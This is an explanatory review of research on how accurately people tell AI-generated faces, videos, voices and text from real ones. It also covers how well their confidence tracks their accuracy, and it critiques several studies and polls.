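*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) tested how well super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and two groups of ordinary viewers could judge whether faces were real or synthetic. The two ordinary groups caught 31% and 30% of the synthetic faces, and their average d′ scores were −0.49 and −0.47. These figures imply that ordinary viewers accepted roughly 70% of the synthetic faces as real, but only about 50% of the real ones.

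A negative d′ means viewers perceive a difference but interpret it backwards. Someone with a d′ of −0.49 would score about 60% by reversing every answer. The super-recognisers caught 41% of the AI-made faces and had a d′ of 0.02, so their skill with faces only brought them up to chance.

The usual explanation is that face generators reproduce what is most common in their training photographs. The generated faces are therefore close to average, with few distinctive features, and people find average faces familiar and attractive. Real faces have asymmetries and oddities that viewers can mistake for computer errors.

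The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which Natalie Ebner's team showed 80 faces, half of them AI-generated, to 126 adults aged 18 to 89. Both younger and older adults rated the AI faces as more real than the real ones, and the bias was stronger in older adults. A possible explanation is that the anterior insula, a region that helps register important or suspicious information, was less active while participants looked at AI faces. The weaker its response, the more real participants thought the AI faces were.

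The scans do not show whether low insula activity makes a face seem trustworthy or whether a face that seems ordinary produces little insula activity. Insula activity also did not differ significantly between age groups, so it does not explain why older adults had the stronger bias.

Only some AI faces are hyperreal, and the strength of the effect varies even among tests of the same generator. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed StyleGAN2 faces and real photographs to 2,203 American undergraduates after removing images with visible defects. The students judged 69% of the fakes and 67% of the photographs to be real. They also rated every face from 1 (fake) to 10 (real), and a random photograph had only a 53% chance of getting a higher rating than a random fake. In Guo and colleagues' test, the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 faces were far too easy to identify as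 fake for most viewers to have found them hyperreal. The effect depends on plain, average-looking portraits, so it disappears when a generator makes everybody look like a fashion model.

### Video

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also showed 70 ten-second videos to 1,901 students. The videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 collection in which most fakes put one person's face on another's body or alter a person's expression. The students recognised 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fakes, an overall accuracy of 63%. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, 110 people scored 59.5% on videos from the same collection on their first attempt, and 63.3% on another older set. Viewers of more recent videos did better in three 2026 papers. They scored 76% in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, 81% in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, and 74% and 78% on two sets in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve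 Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, by Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian.

Most of these fakes are real recordings with a changed face, while newer generators produce the entire scene. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same viewers spot each kind. The AI model Gemini 2.5 described 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking in public. Seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 then made clips from these descriptions, and the three open-source ones mostly also made clips that started from the first frame of the real video. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, each judged whether 30 silent five-second clips were real or AI-made. Ten clips came from the new set and ten from each of two older collections. Many volunteers took part more than once.

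Viewers caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the older ones. Their accuracy on real clips hardly changed, at 76.0% for the new set and 75.5% and 72.8% for the older ones. The paper, subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, describes 52.6% as "barely above chance". This repeats the mistake made with the 55.5% in the meta-analysis, because viewers called only 24% of the real clips fake, less than half the rate for actual fakes. Their d′ was 0.77 on the new set and 1.35 and 1.13 on the older ones, so they were much worse at telling the new fakes from real clips but still did better than chance.

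For one generator, LTX 2.3, viewers flagged 25.2% of the clips made from a real first frame as AI-made. They flagged real videos at about the same rate, so they showed little ability to tell the two apart. Detection software did considerably better on those clips than on most others, so the clips still contain traces of the generator that people don't notice.

As with portraits, the AI videos that look best aren't necessarily the hardest to detect. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, which had the highest rating of the seven on a public quality ranking. They caught only 43% of the clips that HunyuanVideo 1.5, the lowest rated, made from text. Each rate comes from roughly 100 answers and could be off by ten points, which is too little to explain the 33-point gap.

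The table collects the tests for which both rates are available. The d′ values follow from the group rates.

| Test | Material | AI-made items caught | Real items recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, audio and video from public tools | 38.8% | 64.6% | 0.09 |
| Pavão | Hand-picked Midjourney v7 images | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.19 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | StyleGAN2 faces | 31% | 67% | −0.06 |
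| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Face-swap and other altered videos, 2020 | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Fully generated videos, 2025–26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72% | 79% | 1.39 |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Deepfake videos | 73.3% | 88.2% | 1.81 |

In every row, people recognise real items more often than they catch fakes, but they do not always lean heavily towards answering "real". Shykula and colleagues did not tell viewers that 15 of the 30 clips were fake, and the number of "real" answers still clustered around the correct 15. People may expect a test to contain equal numbers of real and fake items, which is another way a laboratory differs from a news feed.

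Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (March 2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, avoided that expectation by showing each person only one video. The 365 American participants watched a seven-minute lesson about viruses, either the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. They then said whether they thought someone had digitally altered it. When both face and voice were synthetic, 54% said yes and 28% did not know. For the original, 14% said yes and 39% did not know. The experiment took place in September 2023 with a tool that animated a small portrait, so it is weak evidence about current video. It also used only one lesson by one presenter, and flaws particular to that video may have caused the result.

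### Voices, text and music

There is less evidence on other media, and it is older. Diel and colleagues' audio average includes only eight results, and their search ended in October 2024, so the average excludes later voice and language models. *Warning* (2023) tested cloned speech in English and Mandarin and found similar results in both. Cooke and colleagues' participants scored 55.3% on audio in languages they knew and 52.3% on audio in other languages.

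Better synthetic voices appear to have made detection harder. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), participants judged real and fabricated videos of American presidents. They caught 83% of the fakes in which an actor imitated the president's voice, but 72% of those that used computer-generated speech. These scores are high partly because participants knew what the presidents look and sound like. Listeners can't make that comparison with a stranger's voice on the telephone, and voice generators have improved since the study.

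The 52.0% average for text also comes from tests completed by 2024. Pavão includes a 2025 experiment with excerpts from German theses among those in which people did only slightly better than guessing. Text gives readers little to inspect because it has no skin or shadows, and the stylistic patterns typical of text generators also appear in many people's writing.

Music is missing from Diel and colleagues' four categories, and the 97% from Deezer's survey, a share of listeners, cannot fill the gap.

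### What else moves the score

The choice of test items can change the score as much as the choice of generator. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* caught 73% of all the fakes, but an average of 46% in one curated subset. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people detected 71% of the videos that raters had classed as easy and 25% of those classed as very difficult. Pavão accepts that his choice of images introduces a bias, but defends it because people who post AI portraits also pick their best attempts. This is reasonable for careful deceivers but less so for the many AI pictures that nobody has checked, which would be closer to a random sample of a generator's output.

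Matching the real items to the fakes makes a test harder by removing irrelevant clues. If all the fakes are studio portraits and the real photographs are holiday snaps, a viewer can score well by telling portraits from snaps, without noticing anything artificial. Shykula and colleagues trimmed every clip to the same length and resolution and rejected any with visible text. Matching can also add a clue. Pavão points out that someone who notices two similar pictures in his test may guess that one is real and the other an AI copy.

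Studies seem to conflict on whether people who look longer judge more accurately. In Pavão's test, quick answers were close to guesses, and correct answers outnumbered wrong ones only after about 15 seconds. Shykula and colleagues found that correct answers were faster, with a median of 6.5 seconds against 8.7 for wrong ones. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* also found that viewers took longer when they were wrong. But participants in all these studies chose how long to look, and people look longest at items they find difficult, so the timings don't measure the effect of extra time on a given image. Cooke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that did control viewing time, in which short exposure and distraction made people worse at detecting synthetic video.

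Compression and small screens hide fine detail, so they should matter most where the clues are small. StyleGAN3's skin patterns would vanish on a phone, but the excessive polish of a Stable Diffusion portrait would survive. Poor quality doesn't always lower scores, however. Postiglione and colleagues reported 78% for home videos that people had recorded on their own devices and 74% for a benchmark drawn from YouTube. Different people watched each set and the fakes came from different tools, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of quality either.

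### Whether one detection rate can stand for all

Because so many factors matter, no single percentage describes how well people detect AI-made content. The pooled 55.5% averages results across the generators, clips and viewers that researchers happened to choose up to 2024. Its confidence interval reflects uncertainty about that average, so the next study's result could easily fall outside it. In Shykula and colleagues' experiment, the same pool of viewers caught 25% of the fakes from one generator and 97% of those from another.

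A detection rate is useful when it is reported with the material, the viewers and both kinds of error, because readers can then tell which situations the test resembles. For example, volunteers from mostly technical universities identified 53% of silent five-second clips from seven recent video generators as AI-generated, but wrongly rejected 24% of real clips.

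## Self-ratings compared with the same people's test scores

Polls and detection tests usually involve different people. A few researchers have collected both a self-rating and a test score from the same participants, but their findings differ on whether people are overconfident. Much of the difference comes from when the researchers asked for the self-rating, what scale they used and which items they put in the test.

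### Expected and actual scores on 18 videos

Xue and colleagues made the most complete comparison. They recruited US adults in November 2025 through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and race. They wrote prompts for everyday scenes, such as someone preparing avocado toast, and ran them through OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. They matched each AI clip with real footage on the same topic from social media, advertisements, documentaries or the news. Each person watched 18 of the 42 clips, which were silent and about seven seconds long, and nobody saw both versions of a topic.

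Before the first clip, participants expected to get 61.9% right on average. They scored 62.5%, so they underestimated themselves by an average of 0.6 percentage points, a difference too small to tell apart from zero. Their average certainty about individual answers was 63.7%, 1.2 points above their score. The gap was larger in *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), where viewers of deepfake videos with sound averaged 77.6% confidence and 65.6% accuracy.

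Participants were less accurate about their rank. On average, they placed their skill at about the 63rd percentile of American adults. The average percentile rank within any group is 50, so they placed themselves 12.8 points too high.

The close match between 61.9% and 62.5% depends partly on the choice of clips. Participants gave their estimates before seeing any clips, so they couldn't take the difficulty into account. Xue and colleagues had discarded AI videos that looked artificial overall, tested the rest on 100 people, and kept those of suitable difficulty, on which people averaged 60% correct. If the clips had been as hard as Pavão's Midjourney images, on which people scored 54%, the same estimates would have been about 8 points too high. If they had been as easy as Kim and Kim's portraits, the estimates would have been 23 points too low.

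Individuals also commonly misjudged their scores by 20 points in either direction, as the gap between expected and actual scores had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 22 points. Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Fatima, Wu and Uzun on AI-manipulated videos, in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% underconfident. The table divides the 973 participants by how many of the 18 clips they judged correctly.

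| Clips judged correctly | People | Actual score | Expected score | Actual rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 247 | 45% | 59% | 13 | 59 |
| 10–11 | 275 | 59% | 61% | 40 | 60 |
| 12–13 | 259 | 69% | 64% | 67 | 66 |
| 14–18 | 192 | 82% | 64% | 90 | 67 |

Actual scores rise by 37 points from the lowest group to the highest, but expected scores rise by less than 6. Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who perform badly to overrate themselves most.

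Much of the pattern is probably luck, because the test had only 18 clips. If everyone had the same skill, scores would still have a standard deviation of about 11.4 points, and Xue and colleagues observed 13.7. Luck therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance in scores. People in the lowest group were unlucky as well as less skilled, and people in the highest group were lucky. On a much longer test, the lowest group would probably score about 57% and the highest about 69%. Their expectations of 59% and 64% would then be wrong by 2 and 5 points, instead of 14 and 18.

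Expected scores still predicted actual scores poorly. The spreads that Xue and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.13 between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone who expected to score ten points more than another participant scored about one point more on average. A longer test would reduce the role of luck and raise the correlation, but only to about 0.23. Estimated rank predicted actual rank hardly any better, with a correlation of 0.15.

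### Who overrated themselves

Older participants, frequent users of generative AI and people who rated their AI literacy highly were more overconfident on all three measures. Xue and colleagues estimated each link while holding the other characteristics constant.

AI literacy had the strongest link with overestimation. People who rated themselves one point higher on its seven-point scale overestimated their scores by about 11 points more. This result is partly circular, because the scale is a self-rating of the ability to recognise AI. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'", and people who rate themselves highly on such statements can be expected to predict high scores too. The result is still informative because the statements resemble the questions that pollsters ask. People who gave themselves high ratings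 did score better than others, but they also overestimated their scores by more.

Frequent users of AI tools likewise scored better than occasional users and overrated themselves more. Their experience seems to have taught them something about AI video and made them overestimate how much they had learnt. But people who already feel confident with technology may also use AI tools more often.

Republicans overestimated their scores by about 5 points more than Democrats, mainly because they scored lower while rating themselves about the same. Gender, education and income made no reliable difference to any of the three measures.

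### Overprecision and willingness to share

After judging each clip, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends if it appeared in their feed. The average answer was 2.4. People with more overprecision, meaning more certainty than their accuracy warranted, were more willing to share. Each standard deviation of overprecision (about 21 points) was associated with an answer about a third of a point higher, after adjusting for demographics, AI use and the other two kinds of overconfidence. Those two, overestimation and overplacement, each had a small link with sharing when tested alone, but neither link was reliable once the model included overprecision. How often people used AI tools had a stronger link with sharing than any of the three, at about 0.6 of a point per standard deviation.

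More overprecision went with more willingness to share clips that people judged human-made, and less willingness to share clips they judged AI-generated. One explanation is that people share what they feel sure is real and hold back what they feel sure is fake, which doesn't require overconfidence. Xue and colleagues calculate overprecision for a single clip as certainty minus 100 if the answer was right and minus 0 if it was wrong, so the measure rises with certainty even when the person has good reason to be certain.

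The correlation might also come from how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to pick high numbers would report both high certainty and high willingness to share. Xue and colleagues collected the two answers moments apart, and they acknowledge that this might have contributed to the correlation. They also note that asking people to judge a clip's source first may have made the source matter more to them than it would in an ordinary feed.

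People may share an AI video for amusement or to ask a friend's opinion, so being willing to share one doesn't mean they were fooled. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have described the clip as real when sharing it.

### Portraits, with the rating after the test

In Kim and Kim's study, the rank correlation between self-rated confidence and score was 0.41 among the 1,330 participants who used phones and 0.27 among the 334 who used computers. Both are well above the 0.13 for Xue and colleagues' participants.

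One likely reason is that Kim and Kim asked for the rating after the test. By then, participants had judged 24 portraits, and the four practice ones had come with answers. They didn't see their scores until after the survey, but they knew what the fakes looked like and how often they had hesitated.

Age also contributed to the correlation. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, or roughly 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65, and older participants were less confident too. This pattern would produce a correlation even if confidence were unrelated to skill among people of the same age. However, when Kim and Kim adjusted for age, sex, exposure to AI and the visual cues people reported using, confidence remained one of the strongest predictors of accuracy on phones. On computers, accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points per year, which may be why the correlation there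 was weaker.

Kim and Kim treat confidence as a possible influence on accuracy. In their statistical model for phone users, lower confidence accounts for about a sixth of the decline in accuracy with age. But participants rated their confidence after the test, so finding the portraits hard could have lowered their confidence instead.

Participants volunteered, and their only reward was a score report and a playful title based on performance. People who doubt their ability to spot fakes, or have no interest in AI, are less likely to play such a game. The participants' average confidence is therefore a poor estimate of the public's, although self-selection may have less effect on the link between confidence and score.

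### The Yale poll's two pairs of faces

The Yale Youth Poll, run by Yale undergraduates, asked respondents to rate their confidence before taking a test. Verasight interviewed 3,429 registered voters between 9 and 23 March 2026, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34, according to the poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026). That summary doesn't mention the test, which Dozier (2026) describes in *Gen Z’s Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You’d Expect*, an article in The Nation. Respondents saw two pairs of headshots. Two of the four faces came from the picture library Adobe Stock, and Google's Nano Banana 2.0 generated the other two from one-sentence descriptions.

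Dozier, a Yale student who researches young voters, writes that a majority of Americans were highly confident that they could spot AI-generated media. He adds that 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 could identify AI images only half the time, and concludes that young people are overconfident.

Dozier doesn't say how the poll arranged the faces. If each pair set a stock photograph beside an AI face and respondents had to pick out the AI one, a person could score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone who guessed would then get both right a quarter of the time, one right half of the time and neither right a quarter of the time. Dozier's 80% could mean two things, and the results would tell us little about individual skill in either case:

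- If 80% got at most one pair right, the figure for pure guessing is 75%. Young voters then did slightly worse than guessers, perhaps because an AI face looked more natural than the stock photograph beside it. Stock portraits are often polished, and polish is one of the things viewers associate with AI.
- If 80% got exactly one pair right, the figure for guessing is 50%. The result would then require one pair that nearly everybody judged correctly and another that nearly everybody got wrong.

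If respondents instead judged the four faces one at a time, guessers would get at most two right 69% of the time, also not far below 80%.

Two pairs are also too few to sort people into good and bad detectors. Someone who picks the AI face in three out of four pairs on average would still get at least one of the two wrong 44% of the time. Interviewing thousands of people gives a precise estimate of how hard these two pairs were, but not of how hard AI headshots are in general.

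The confidence figure is uncertain too, because Dozier doesn't give the question or the answer options. A "highly" confident majority would be well above the 12% in Pew's survey and the 45% in Verasight's November poll, so he may be counting people who gave a milder answer. The headline also attributes the result to Generation Z, although people in their early thirties are usually counted as millennials.

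### Veriff's score of 0.07

Veriff, which sells identity verification, commissioned a longer test from the research firm Kantar. In February 2026, Kantar surveyed 3,000 people aged 18 to 64 from an online panel, 1,000 each in the US, the UK and Brazil. Respondents assessed 16 visuals. Eight were real, and eight were AI images, AI videos or face swaps. They judged some visuals one at a time and compared others side by side.

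Veriff's *Most Americans can't tell a deepfake from reality* (2026) scores people from −1 (every answer wrong) to 1 (every answer right), with 0 the result of guessing. Americans averaged 0.07, which Veriff calls "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing". Britons also averaged 0.07, and Brazilians 0.08. Veriff doesn't give the formula, but the simplest one that fits is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which would make 0.07 about 53.5% correct. Biometric Update's *Veriff dares you to take the Deepfake Quiz* reports a similar average, 55%, on Veriff's public quiz of 12 visuals.

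An average score of 0.07 across 1,000 people is distinguishable from guessing, contrary to the claim that it isn't. If everyone guessed on 16 visuals, individual scores would have a standard deviation of 0.25, but the average of 1,000 people would typically differ from zero by only about 0.008, and 0.07 is nearly nine times that. The conclusion holds whatever formula is used to calculate the scores. Scores on this scale are most spread out when half the people score −1 and half score 1, and even then the average would typically differ from zero by only 0.03, less than half of 0.07.

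Veriff's own definitions also contradict the claim. In *The deepfake reality*, the company's account of the British results, Bondar-Mucci writes that the researchers counted scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as chance level, and describes 0.07 as slightly better than chance. The American scores contradict the claim too. About 30% of respondents scored below chance level, 15% at it and 56% above it, whereas guessing would put equal numbers above and below.

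The statement would be fair about one person, since 16 answers are too few to show whether someone with a score of 0.07 was guessing. It is also fair to call the average poor. These respondents were about 53.5% accurate, the same as the people who judged Pavão's hand-picked images.

However, the average depends heavily on the visuals. Shown two videos of a woman side by side, 70% of Americans chose the deepfake as the real one. In the comparison with a man, 52% answered correctly. Assuming the pair with the woman counts as two of the 16 visuals, the average would have been 5 points higher, at nearly 59%, if 70% had judged that pair correctly instead of 30%.

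### Confident people in Veriff's survey

About half of the respondents in the US and Brazil, and 44% in the UK, were confident they could identify deepfakes. Veriff's publications differ on whether the confident respondents scored better. According to the press release, more confident Americans did slightly better on average. Veriff's *Half of Americans are confident they can spot a deepfake*, an article promoting the same survey, states that confidence has "almost no relationship" to performance and that "almost none" of the confident half can spot a deepfake. Bondar-Mucci reports that higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy in Britain. The Brazilian version of *The deepfake reality* reports no such link.

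Tarre (2026), in *Britons no better than Americans at spotting deepfakes*, reports that nearly 29% of confident British respondents scored below chance, compared with 32% of all British respondents. This implies a figure of about 34% for those who didn't describe themselves as confident. With 440 people in the confident group and 560 in the other, the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with a weak link between confidence and accuracy, like the one in Xue and colleagues' experiment, and with no link.

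Veriff also warns that about 7% of respondents are "high-risk" because they score below chance level, feel highly confident and rarely or never verify suspicious content. This group is hard to identify with a test of only 16 visuals. If every American had the same 53.5% chance of being right about each visual, about 30% of them would still get fewer than eight right by luck alone, the same share that Veriff found below chance level. If Kantar repeated the test with new visuals, many people in the high-risk group could therefore leave it, and others could enter it.

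Veriff has a commercial interest in how readers interpret these results. Its publications recommend the kind of product it sells, automated AI-driven checks that don't rely on customers to spot fakes. That doesn't invalidate the data, and Kantar's test is much longer than Yale's. But Veriff's most quotable claims overstate its results in ways that favour its products.

### Asking before or after the test

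A self-rating before a test reflects a person's existing impression of their ability, and a rating afterwards also reflects how the test went. The best way to isolate the effect of timing is to ask the same people before and after the test.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, compared people's self-ratings with their test scores on a related task. Participants looked at 20 social media profiles and tried to tell ordinary users from social bots, which are accounts at least partly controlled by software. They rated their ability to recognise bots on a seven-point scale before and after the task, with no feedback in between. The average rating fell from 4.8 to 4.2.

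The later ratings were no more accurate. People who rated themselves one point higher before the task judged about 1 percentage point more profiles correctly, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. Ratings given after the task had no reliable link to accuracy. People whose confidence rose during the task did slightly worse than the others. Yan and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing any profiles, so part of the drop may come from the repetition.

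Confidence can also fall while performance improves. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), participants tried to distinguish real product reviews from AI-written ones, also without feedback. They became slightly faster and more accurate as they went along, but their confidence steadily declined. Looking closely at difficult items may make people aware of how little evidence they have, even when their guesses are improving.

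In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, participants were overconfident even after corrective feedback. Their confidence correlated with their performance on FakeAVCeleb, one of the study's two collections of deepfake videos, but not on the other.

The table summarises how closely self-ratings followed scores in these studies.

| Study | Self-rating | When people gave it | Link with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
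| Xue and colleagues | Expected number correct out of 18 | Before | Correlation of about 0.13 |
| Yan and colleagues | Ability to recognise bots, 1–7 | Before | Correlation of about 0.1 |
| Yan and colleagues | Ability to recognise bots, 1–7 | After | No reliable link |
| Kim and Kim | Confidence in detecting AI images, 1–5 | After | Correlation of 0.41 on phones, 0.27 on computers |
| *Fooling the Mind Twice* | Confidence level | After, with feedback | Linked for one set of videos, not for the other |
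| Veriff, US | Confidence in identifying deepfakes | Not stated | Slightly higher scores among the confident |
| Bondar-Mucci, Brazil | Confidence in identifying deepfakes | Not stated | No link |

Taking a test seems to make self-ratings more accurate only when people can tell how well they are doing. Most of Kim and Kim's participants found the fakes easy to spot, and those who struggled probably noticed. Yan and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous profiles, which gave people little sense of whether they were right. The two studies also used different tasks and samples, so other differences between them could explain the results. Xue and colleagues asked participants to estimate their score and rank again after the last clip, which could test the idea, but they do not report the answers.

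People who answer an opinion poll have usually not just taken a detection test, so their self-ratings are more like those that Xue and colleagues and Yan and colleagues collected before testing. Those pre-test ratings were almost useless for telling skilled people from unskilled ones.

### Age

In YouGov's surveys, young adults were much more confident than older ones, and most of these tests suggest they are also better at detection. Accuracy fell with age in Kim and Kim's portrait test, Xue and colleagues' video test, the bot experiment and the product review experiment, and older respondents in Veriff's survey generally scored somewhat lower. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's test, women in their fifties scored about 8 points below men of the same age, and women in their sixties 16 points below. Women's confidence also fell more steeply with age than men's.

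By contrast, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that older participants were more likely to identify a deepfake correctly, by 3.3 percentage points for every ten years of age, and that self-reported confidence made no difference. But participants had only one deepfake to find, so older people may have been more likely to notice something particular to that video. Tests with many items are better evidence about age in general.

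The studies disagree more about whether older people overestimate their ability. In Kim and Kim's experiment, both confidence and accuracy fell with age. Xue and colleagues found that older participants scored lower without rating themselves proportionately lower, so they were more overconfident. In Veriff's survey, the high-risk group was less common among the oldest respondents in the UK and Brazil, but not in the US.

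The samples may explain part of the conflict. Xue and colleagues' older participants belonged to an online panel whose members regularly do tasks on a screen, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people their age and rate themselves higher. The analysis may also have contributed, because Xue and colleagues held AI literacy constant and so compared older and younger people who gave themselves similar ratings for recognising AI. If the older people in that comparison score lower, they will look overconfident even if older people in general are modest about their abilities. But the unadjusted averages show the same pattern, so the adjustment can't be the whole explanation.

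## Confidence in single judgements

People who misjudge their general ability may still know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. For example, a viewer might judge 60% of a set of portraits correctly, and say "90% sure" whenever they are right and "70% sure" whenever they are wrong. Their average confidence is 82%, which is 22 points too high, but their individual ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. They could check the answers they were less sure of and trust the rest. A finding that people are overconfident on average therefore does not show whether their confidence in single judgements is useful.

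### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure is the gap between average certainty and the share of correct answers. The gap was only about one percentage point for Xue and colleagues' participants.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a more detailed measure. Researchers sort judgements into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

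ECE = Σ (judgements in bin ÷ all judgements) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose someone is 60% sure of 40 answers and gets 24 right, then is 90% sure of 60 answers and gets 45 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 15 points. Weighted by the number of answers, they average 9 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the ECE.

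Gamma measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It compares each right answer with each wrong one and ignores pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong one did. A gamma of 1 means the right answer had the higher confidence in every remaining pair, 0.2 means it did in 60% of them, and 0 means confidence was unrelated to accuracy. A related measure, the type-2 AUROC, is the share of all pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight.

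Researchers also correlate average confidence with average accuracy, either across people or across items. A correlation across people shows whether more confident people are more accurate, but people can't use it to work out which of their own answers to doubt.

### Early evidence of overconfidence

Researchers who describe people as overconfident about deepfakes often cite *Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021). Participants watched 16 videos, half of them deepfakes, and rated their confidence for each, with 100% meaning complete confidence. They got 57.6% right. Average confidence per video ranged from 73.7% to 82.5%, at least 16 percentage points above overall accuracy.

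Viewers' confidence hardly varied with the difficulty of the video. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% on the hardest video to 77.6% on the easiest, so confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 27 points on the hardest and was within five points of it on the easiest. The size of the average gap therefore depends on which videos the researchers chose. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, object that Köbis and colleagues picked the most convincing fakes in the collection. Averages for each video also can't show whether individual viewers were more confident when they were right.

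The subtitle also overstates how poorly people detect fakes. Participants called 67% of the videos authentic, which implies that they caught about 40% of the fakes and recognised about 75% of the real videos, a poor result but better than guessing.

*Unmasking Illusions* measured confidence only once, after each of the 110 participants had judged 80 videos and seen the correct answer every time, so its results can't show which individual answers people doubted. Despite this feedback, participants overestimated their accuracy by 12 points, reporting 77.6% confidence against 65.6% accuracy. The 80 judgements covered 40 videos, each shown twice, and accuracy rose from 63.3% in the first round to 68.0% in the second. If participants were thinking of their recent answers when they rated their confidence, the gap was closer to 10 points.

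### Faces judged one at a time

Bray and colleagues tested whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They showed each of 280 people 20 faces, drawn from 50 Flickr portraits and 50 unselected StyleGAN2 images, and asked how confident they were in each answer on a nine-point scale. One group got no help beforehand. Others saw labelled examples of AI-made faces or read a list of tell-tale signs, and some could consult the list during the test.

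Accuracy was 62% overall. Gamma, which measures how closely confidence tracks accuracy, averaged 0.06 in the group without help, not significantly different from zero. It was 0.13 among people who had seen examples, 0.21 among those who had read the advice once and 0.14 among those who also had reminders. Even at 0.21, people were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one in only about 60% of pairs. Bray and colleagues describe confidence as unrelated to accuracy, which is slightly too strong for the groups that had help, because their gammas were reliably above zero.

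Confident people were no more accurate than others. In three of the four groups, the correlation between a person's average confidence and accuracy was between −0.02 and 0.04. For the other group, which read the advice once, the paper reports a correlation of −0.51 with a p-value above 0.7. These two figures can't both be right, because chance would almost never produce so strong a correlation among 82 people. The −0.51 is probably a misprint for a number near zero.

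People had a slight sense of which faces were difficult. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85%, and average confidence was somewhat higher for images that people judged more accurately (correlation 0.33). But average confidence per image was always between 5.8 and 8.1 out of 9, so people were fairly sure even about the faces that most of them misjudged.

PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) describes an experiment in which 124 White Americans judged whether White faces were real or AI-generated. The less accurate participants tended to be more confident. The AI-made faces were hyperreal. If viewers notice a difference between the two kinds of face but mistake which kind it indicates, those who notice it most clearly could be both the most confident and the most often wrong.

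### Sixty videos per person

Postiglione and colleagues collected many more judgements from each person. One group of 100 people watched videos from the YouTube-based benchmark, and another 100 watched the home videos and face-swapped versions of them. Each person rated 60 videos on a five-point scale from "Definitely Authentic" to "Definitely a Deepfake". The researchers converted each rating into a probability that the video was fake, then used that probability to calculate confidence in the answer, from 50% (no idea) to 100% (complete certainty).

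On the benchmark, people were 74% accurate, and their confidence averaged 87% when they were right and 74% when they were wrong. On the home videos, they were 78% accurate, and their confidence averaged 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. Their overall confidence was therefore about 84% on the benchmark and 87% on the home videos, 9 or 10 points higher than their accuracy. They were also about 13 points more confident when right than when wrong. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people, because the comparison pools everyone's answers and the more accurate participants were also more confident on average.

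The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128 on the benchmark and 0.103 on the home videos. People were overconfident when they said a video was real and underconfident when they said it was a deepfake. Bray and colleagues' figures suggest a similar pattern. Among their participants who had no help, confidence averaged 7.2 out of 9 for "real" answers and 5.9 for "AI-generated" answers, although it was almost the same whether the face was actually real or AI-made.

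People were confidently wrong in 19% of benchmark judgements and 17% of home-video judgements. Postiglione and colleagues define "confidently wrong" as a rating more than 0.7 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. If the five answers were evenly spaced, this includes the second-strongest answer as well as "definitely", so not all of these people were certain. Even so, about three-quarters of all mistakes were this far from the truth.

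The researchers also report that the least accurate quarter of viewers were slightly overconfident and the most accurate quarter underconfident. Their calculation makes everyone look less confident than they were, because it rescales confidence so that 50% becomes 0, then subtracts accuracy, for which guessing still gives 0.5. A viewer who guesses every time and reports 50% confidence therefore scores −0.5, which counts as severe underconfidence. Subtracting accuracy from the original confidence shows that the least accurate quarter on the benchmark were overconfident by at least 16 points, and that the most accurate quarter were within about 4 points of their actual score. Luck explains less of this pattern than in Xue and colleagues' 18-clip test, because with 60 videos it accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in scores.

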